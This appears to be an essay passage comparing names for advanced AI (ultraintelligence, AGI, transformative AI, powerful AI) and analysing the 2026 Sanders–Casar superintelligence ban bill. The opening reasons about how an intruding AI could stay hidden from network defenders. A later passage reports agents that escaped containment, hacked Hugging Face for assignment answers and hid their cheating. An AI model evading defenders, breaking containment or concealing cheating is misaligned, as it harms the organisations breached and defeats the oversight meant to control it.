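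To keep power, an AI would have to stay hidden, or become so useful or so threatening that people left it alone. If defenders have a 5 percent chance each week of finding an intruder, its chance of lasting a year is about 7 percent. An AI that had entered ten networks would have roughly an even chance of still being in at least one after a year, provided that the defenders worked separately. If the first defenders to find it warned the others, it could lose all ten within days.

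## The rival names for advanced AI and what each one measures

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network without help, but whether that makes it an artificial general intelligence, or even a superintelligence, depends on the definition. Writers have been naming advanced AI since the 1960s. Some names describe a kind of mind, while others describe how well a system does at tasks or how much it changes the world. A few writers chose names to reject the idea of ranking AI on a single scale.

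### Names for a kind of mind

Good's "ultraintelligent machine" (1965) has to far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's "superintelligence" (1998) has to do so in practically every field, which is a slightly lower standard. A machine that was far better than anyone at everything except writing jokes would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

Vinge used a more loaded word in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where he called godlike minds "Powers". Yudkowsky and other Extropians borrowed it for minds beyond the singularity. Calling a mind a Power assumes that great intelligence brings great power. But the Powers in the novel also depend on their surroundings, since they can live only in the outer reaches of the galaxy, where the laws of physics allow minds like theirs.

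A "Jupiter brain" is a computer with about the mass of a large planet. Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 1999 paper on the physics of such objects, traced the name to fellow transhumanist Keith Henson, who imagined nanomachines turning Jupiter into computers that would run an improved version of himself. The name measures matter and computing power. Light takes almost half a second to cross Jupiter, so a processor performing a billion steps a second would complete nearly half a billion before a message from the far side arrived. Because of such delays, a Jupiter brain might work more like a society than like one quick mind. Its builder would also need control of a planet first, so the concept presupposes resources that the strong thesis has to explain.

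Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is a program that can rewrite itself. The term describes how a mind might grow, whatever its current intelligence. A seed AI can start out less intelligent than a person, and a superintelligence that could not change its own program would not be a seed AI.

Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, which is separate from Bostrom's, defines a "posthuman" as someone who has overcome the biological, neurological and psychological limits of human beings. Greater intelligence is only one feature of a posthuman, along with freedom from ageing and a wider range of emotions. The FAQ also dates Vinge's definition of the singularity to 1986. "Singularity" describes an event and measures how far ahead people can see, so the same event could be a singularity to a bystander but not to the minds causing it.

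### Names for performance on tasks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Small changes to this kind of wording can greatly change forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to do every task by 2047 should also expect them to do every occupation by then. Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording.

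The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence almost anywhere in industry or war. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses it for highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bernie Sanders quoted those words in a Senate speech as evidence that AI companies want to replace workers. The charter's standard can change as AI improves. If AI makes translation almost free, translation no longer makes up much of the economically valuable work, and a larger share of what remains is work that AI does badly.

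*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by how well they perform compared with people. An "emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so AlphaFold was superhuman at one task while the ChatGPT of 2023 was only an emerging general intelligence. It also proposes a separate scale for autonomy, from a tool under a person's control to an agent that acts alone, so a superhuman system could still have very little freedom to act.

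Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that performs at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. They use "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The system must do this on virtually every kind of problem that people care about, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, that means doing better than 300,000 person-years of expert work within a year.

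The imaginary experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this rule, they could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people no longer improves the results. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison between AI alone and people who use AI. Genewein and colleagues decided against the definition partly because it could suggest that people would be unnecessary, even though someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

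Universal AI is at the top of their scale. It is the theoretical agent AIXI, which by definition gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. No computer could do the calculations it requires, so developers can only try to approximate it. An ASI could exist, and it might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. It could then qualify as superintelligent as much because of the number of copies as because of how intelligent each one is.

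### Names for effect on the world

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra made this more precise in a 2020 draft report, defining it as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. If growth rose from 3 to 30 percent a year, the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. Cotra assumed that people would use the software everywhere it was profitable, which removes much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. AI could therefore be transformative in her sense for years before economic growth sped up that much.

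According to a December 2024 report in *The Information*, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This definition measures profit, which a company could also earn from a monopoly on an unremarkable product.

Amodei prefers "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" has too many science-fiction associations. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of many copies that work fast and have access to tools, so the term measures what the whole system is equipped to do as well as how well it thinks.

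Genewein and colleagues add the term "cognitive industrialization" for mental work becoming a cheap commodity. They estimate that the computing cost of running an AI task falls by at least three quarters each year. If this continued, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. On this account, today's AI could change the economy a great deal without getting any smarter.

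### Names that reject the scale

Drexler's "AI services" are bounded tasks that AI systems perform, so the name measures what people can get AI to do rather than how intelligent the systems are. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" is a prediction that would be wrong if AI transformed most of the economy within two or three years, regardless of its test scores. In 2015 Kevin Kelly proposed calling thinking machines "artificial aliens" because he thought their main value would be that they think differently from us. Such a machine might immediately notice something that physicists had missed for a century and still be unable to follow a joke. The name discourages people from ranking such a mind above or below ours, but it gives little indication of whether the machine is dangerous.

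| Name | Who used it, and when | What qualifies | What the name measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | Good, 1965 | Far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity | Mental ability |
| Power | Vinge, 1992 | A godlike mind | Mental ability and dominance together |
| Superintelligence | Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | Mental ability |
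| Seed AI | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Can rewrite itself | Capacity to improve |
| Jupiter brain | Sandberg, 1999 | A computer the size of a planet | Matter and computing power |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | Does most professions as well as a typical person | Performance at work |
| AGI | OpenAI, 2018 | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Performance at work |
| Levels of AGI | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Reaches a given percentile of skilled adults | Performance on tasks |
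| ASI | Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Performance against organisations |
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, 2016 | Changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Effect |
| Powerful AI | Amodei, 2024 | A country of geniuses in a datacenter | Ability, numbers and access |
| AI services | Drexler, 2019 | Delivers a bounded result | Tasks available |
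| Normal technology | Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Spreads slowly and stays under human control | Speed of change |
| Artificial aliens | Kelly, 2015 | Thinks differently from people | Difference in kind |

### What a name takes for granted

Someone who starts from a name for a kind of mind, such as "superintelligence", can slip from "smarter" to "more powerful" without noticing. A superintelligence by definition has better social skills than anyone, but it doesn't follow that it could talk its way out of any confinement, raise money or hire staff. It may be able to do these things, but that depends on who is listening, what they control and whether anyone is checking.

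A name that describes effects has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the cause open. Suppose the world economy starts growing ten times as fast because companies run ten billion copies of an AI that is only as capable as a mediocre office clerk, at a dollar a day each. That would be transformative AI, although no copy is smarter than its human colleagues. Someone told only that AI had transformed the economy could not tell whether the cause was its intelligence, the number of copies or their low price. Conversely, a superintelligence that only proved theorems for a small group of mathematicians might transform nothing outside mathematics.

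The difference affects which warning signs people look for. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly watch test scores, while those who worry about transformative AI watch economic growth, employment and prices. Both groups might miss an AI that was dangerous because it had the passwords to a power grid.

### One system under five definitions

We can test how far these definitions differ by applying them to a hypothetical system that combines the strongest results of several of the best AI systems of 2026. It proves major theorems with a mathematician's guidance and completes programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. But it only ties with professional forecasters, and in the standard setup it still fails some ARC-AGI-3 puzzles that people can solve. Most American businesses do not use AI, and productivity is growing no faster than it has over the past two years.

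| Definition | Does the system qualify? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | It only ties with people at forecasting |
| Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI | Superhuman at some tasks, and anywhere from emerging to expert overall | The meaning of "most tasks" |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | No | It is not superhuman at virtually everything |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Partly | It has the tools and the copies, but does not outthink Nobel laureates in most fields |
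| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Not yet | The economy has changed little |

When a system performs unevenly across tasks, its overall grade on Morris and colleagues' scale is uncertain because it depends on how many tasks count as "most tasks". Suppose examiners choose ten tasks, and the system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on six, reaches the median on two, and falls below the median on the other two. The system is expert if "most" means more than half, competent if it means at least eight in ten, and emerging if it means at least nine in ten.

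Superhuman performance in one field is not enough to meet the ASI standard. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold for this reason, and they judge that current models, though superhuman in many respects, are not yet general enough to count even as AGI. Even within one field, the standard is hard to test. Generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so tens of thousands of them working for ten years would plausibly have failed too, and an AI that proved it might meet the standard within mathematics. But nobody has ever organised such a group, so the comparison will always involve some guesswork.

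Cotra's definition of transformative AI is harder to apply than Karnofsky's because it requires estimating how fast the economy would grow if every business that could profit from AI already used it. Existing growth figures are not enough to determine that rate.

If every company adopted the system tomorrow, it might become transformative without getting any closer to being ultraintelligent. A successor that far outperformed every forecaster and solved every puzzle would be closer to Good's definition, even if nobody outside the laboratory used it.

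### A prohibition and two company slogans

Outside research, the choice of words can determine what people are asking a government to forbid. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Because the benchmark was one company's product, anyone could roughly tell which systems the wording covered, but it would soon have become outdated.

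The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead named a kind of AI, superintelligence. Its signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition on developing it until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A March 2026 draft bill by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes both conditions.

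The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This standard is high enough to exclude existing products, which probably helped people with very different politics to sign. But a system could be better than anyone at breaking into computers and designing viruses and still fall outside the definition because it was poor at enough other tasks. If AI's abilities remain as uneven as they have been, the most dangerous ones could arrive well before any system the Statement would prohibit.

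Companies have also used "superintelligence" for what they plan to build. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence" to help each user reach their own goals, and contrasted it with AI that a central authority would direct towards automating all valuable work. "Personal" describes who gives the AI instructions and implies no limit on its capability. If Meta runs the computers, though, it can change or withdraw the service.

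Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced "humanist superintelligence" that November. He described AI that serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in fields such as medicine. A system confined to medicine would not be a superintelligence under the definitions given by Bostrom or by Genewein and colleagues.

In 2025 Microsoft reported that its main medical example, a diagnostic system, had solved up to 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, while experienced doctors averaged about 20 percent. The doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI, so the test is better evidence of how the system compares with unaided doctors than of how it compares with a hospital.

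President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that he preferred "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes AI sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which applies the strong thesis to countries.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would make the definition of superintelligence a matter of criminal law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. It also reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass Congress.

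The wording changed within those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the introduced text, as described in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A machine exactly as good as people would have been a superintelligence under the September summary. Another Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines AGI with nearly the same phrase as the summary, "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks".

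The clause about easy modification could have mattered as much as the change of verb. GPT-6.2 Astra reached its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with a specially adapted setup. If a prosecutor treated such a setup as an easy modification, a company could break the law because of software that someone else built around its model.

Both versions contain a second definition, which covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill therefore has one definition of superintelligence based on ability and another based on power, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The second adds little if the strong thesis is right, because a mind far more intelligent than ours could disempower us anyway. If the weak thesis is right, the definitions cover different systems. For example, a brilliant theorem prover with no access to anything might meet only the first, while a less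 brilliant system in control of an army might meet only the second.

An earlier Senate bill, by contrast, requires a system to meet all three of its conditions. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the 2025 proposal, which would have the government test AI for signs of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to evade human control. This definition covers fewer systems than any one of the conditions would alone.

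The Sanders and Casar bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors define by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Training computation is easy to measure, but it is only an input to a model's capability. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about twice the threshold in 2022. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the threshold.

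### Would the bill ban today's AI?

The broadest part of the bill covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", or traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic might or might not count as "greatly". But Sanders and Casar had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. By their account, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already run.

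Other traits are also broad. According to Roll Call, they include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The deception trait, taken literally, would cover a poker program that bluffs, and such programs have beaten professional players since the 2010s. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, but a court would have to find that distinction in the bill's text. Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

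The objection is right about the wording, but how much it matters depends on the main question. If the strong thesis is right, a ban that applies only once a superintelligence exists comes too late, and lawmakers have to forbid the steps that lead to it. If the weak thesis is right, they could instead restrict what existing systems may control, and a ban on possessing a superintelligence is much harder to justify. The incident that Sanders cited when he announced the bill supports the concern about access. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. The agents were not superintelligent under any of the stricter definitions, but their skill, their numbers and their route to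 the internet made them dangerous.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the ban for other reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a new agency and was open to a temporary pause, but thought a permanent ban on all superhuman AI was too broad. He also called the proposal naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, and warned that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. The ten-task example supports his point about benchmarks, because an official who picked the tasks or defined "most" could decide who went to prison.

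In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hoped some Republicans might support. It would name a process instead of a kind of mind, much as Narayanan had suggested. But the existing bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A workable law would have to specify how much of the AI research people must still do.

Marcus preferred wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who avoids the word "superintelligence". Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems well below the current frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority that they could control them. Because it includes autonomy, this wording better reflects what a system could do in the world, and the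 rule would still apply to a model that was bad at telling jokes. The authority would still face a difficult decision under the word "combined", because it would have to weigh a model that reasons better but can't act alone against one that reasons worse but can.
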